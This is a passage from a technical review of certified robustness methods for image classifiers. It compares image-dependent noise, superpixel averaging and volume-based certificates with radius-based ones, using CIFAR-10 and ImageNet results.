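Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the memory by certifying the choice of noise as well as the classification. They prove that the noise may depend on the image if it stays constant throughout the certified region, and they formalise the proof in Lean. One smoothed model selects a noise level from a short list, and this selection has its own certified radius. A second smoothed model classifies the image with that noise level, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. This is compatible with the limits Súkeník and colleagues found, because the noise doesn't vary inside the region.

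At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 39.2% to 45.3% compared with the best earlier image-dependent method. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 41% to 48% at a radius of 1 but fell from 25% to 17% at a radius of 2. A fixed noise level of 0.25 did better on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with 57%, but dropped to 0% at a radius of 1. Choosing noise by image is therefore most useful when one classifier has to be certified at several radii.

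Sun and colleagues use one noise level for the whole image, but their argument also works for a short list of per-pixel noise patterns. The guarantee would then cover the part of the ellipsoid where the choice of pattern is certified to stay the same.

The effective noise can also differ between regions without a noise-choosing network. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, add equally strong noise to every pixel and then average the pixels within each superpixel, a small region of similar colour. Averaging 50 pixels reduces the noise to about a seventh. If the superpixels are fixed, the certificate limits only changes to their averages, so it allows changes of any size that cancel out within a superpixel. If the superpixels depend on the image, Goli and Farnia's theorem requires the averaging to change gradually as the image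 changes. Ordinary superpixels don't meet this condition, because a pixel can switch abruptly from one superpixel to another. The standard radius σr remains valid if the system recomputes the superpixels for every noisy copy, because the averaging is then part of the classifier being smoothed.

### What a large volume can hide

In the four-pixel example, maximising the box's volume raises the geometric mean of the pixel budgets from 0.87 to 0.97 but cuts the most influential pixel's budget from 0.87 to 0.50. This happens because the optimiser takes budget from the pixels where each unit uses up the most margin. The larger box is therefore a worse certificate for someone worried about changes to those pixels.

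The loss is harder to see with more pixels. On an MNIST digit, cutting the budgets of the 20 most influential pixels to a tenth lowers the geometric mean by less than 6%, and raising the other 764 budgets by about 6% restores it. Raw volumes are even less informative. Li and colleagues point out that their ratio of 1.41 corresponds to a volume 1.41^784 (about 10^117) times as large, although the typical side of the box is only 41% longer.

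Unequal noise has the same weakness. Hong and colleagues argue that the centre of an image usually needs less noise because it contains the important details, but less noise also shortens the certified length there. When they learned one noise pattern for a whole dataset, which avoids the problem of recomputing the noise for each image, the volume measure improved greatly but the radius only modestly.

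Eiras and colleagues address the objection by maximising the volume while keeping the shortest length, min(σᵢ)r, at least as large as the best radius achievable with equal noise. The new region then contains the old one. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise and ordinary smoothing training, the average radius rose from 1.23 to 1.81 and the volume measure to 1.98, so most of the gain held in every direction. With uniform noise and a limit on the sum of absolute changes, the volume measure rose from 0.729 to 1.513 while the radius stayed at 0.73. Their optimiser solves a relaxed version of the problem, so the condition still needs to be checked for each image.

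This condition can be too strict for a deterministic certificate. In the four-pixel example, equal budgets already use the whole margin, so no budget can grow unless another shrinks. A minimum budget chosen to match the threat is more practical. In the last row of the table, every budget is at least 0.75 and the geometric mean is still 0.93.

A useful report would include the smallest budget on the influential pixels, the smallest budget overall and the geometric mean of the budgets, alongside the equal budget for the same image. The set of influential pixels has to be chosen before the optimisation, using a separate attribution map.

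The figures should also describe the same certificate. At a radius of 2.25 on CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 65% by radius but 57% by volume. For a single certificate, the volume measure is never smaller than the radius, so the two results must come from different models and can't be used to work out how uneven either model's budgets are. The share of test images on which the unequal region contains the equal one would show how often the extra volume came without losing coverage elsewhere.
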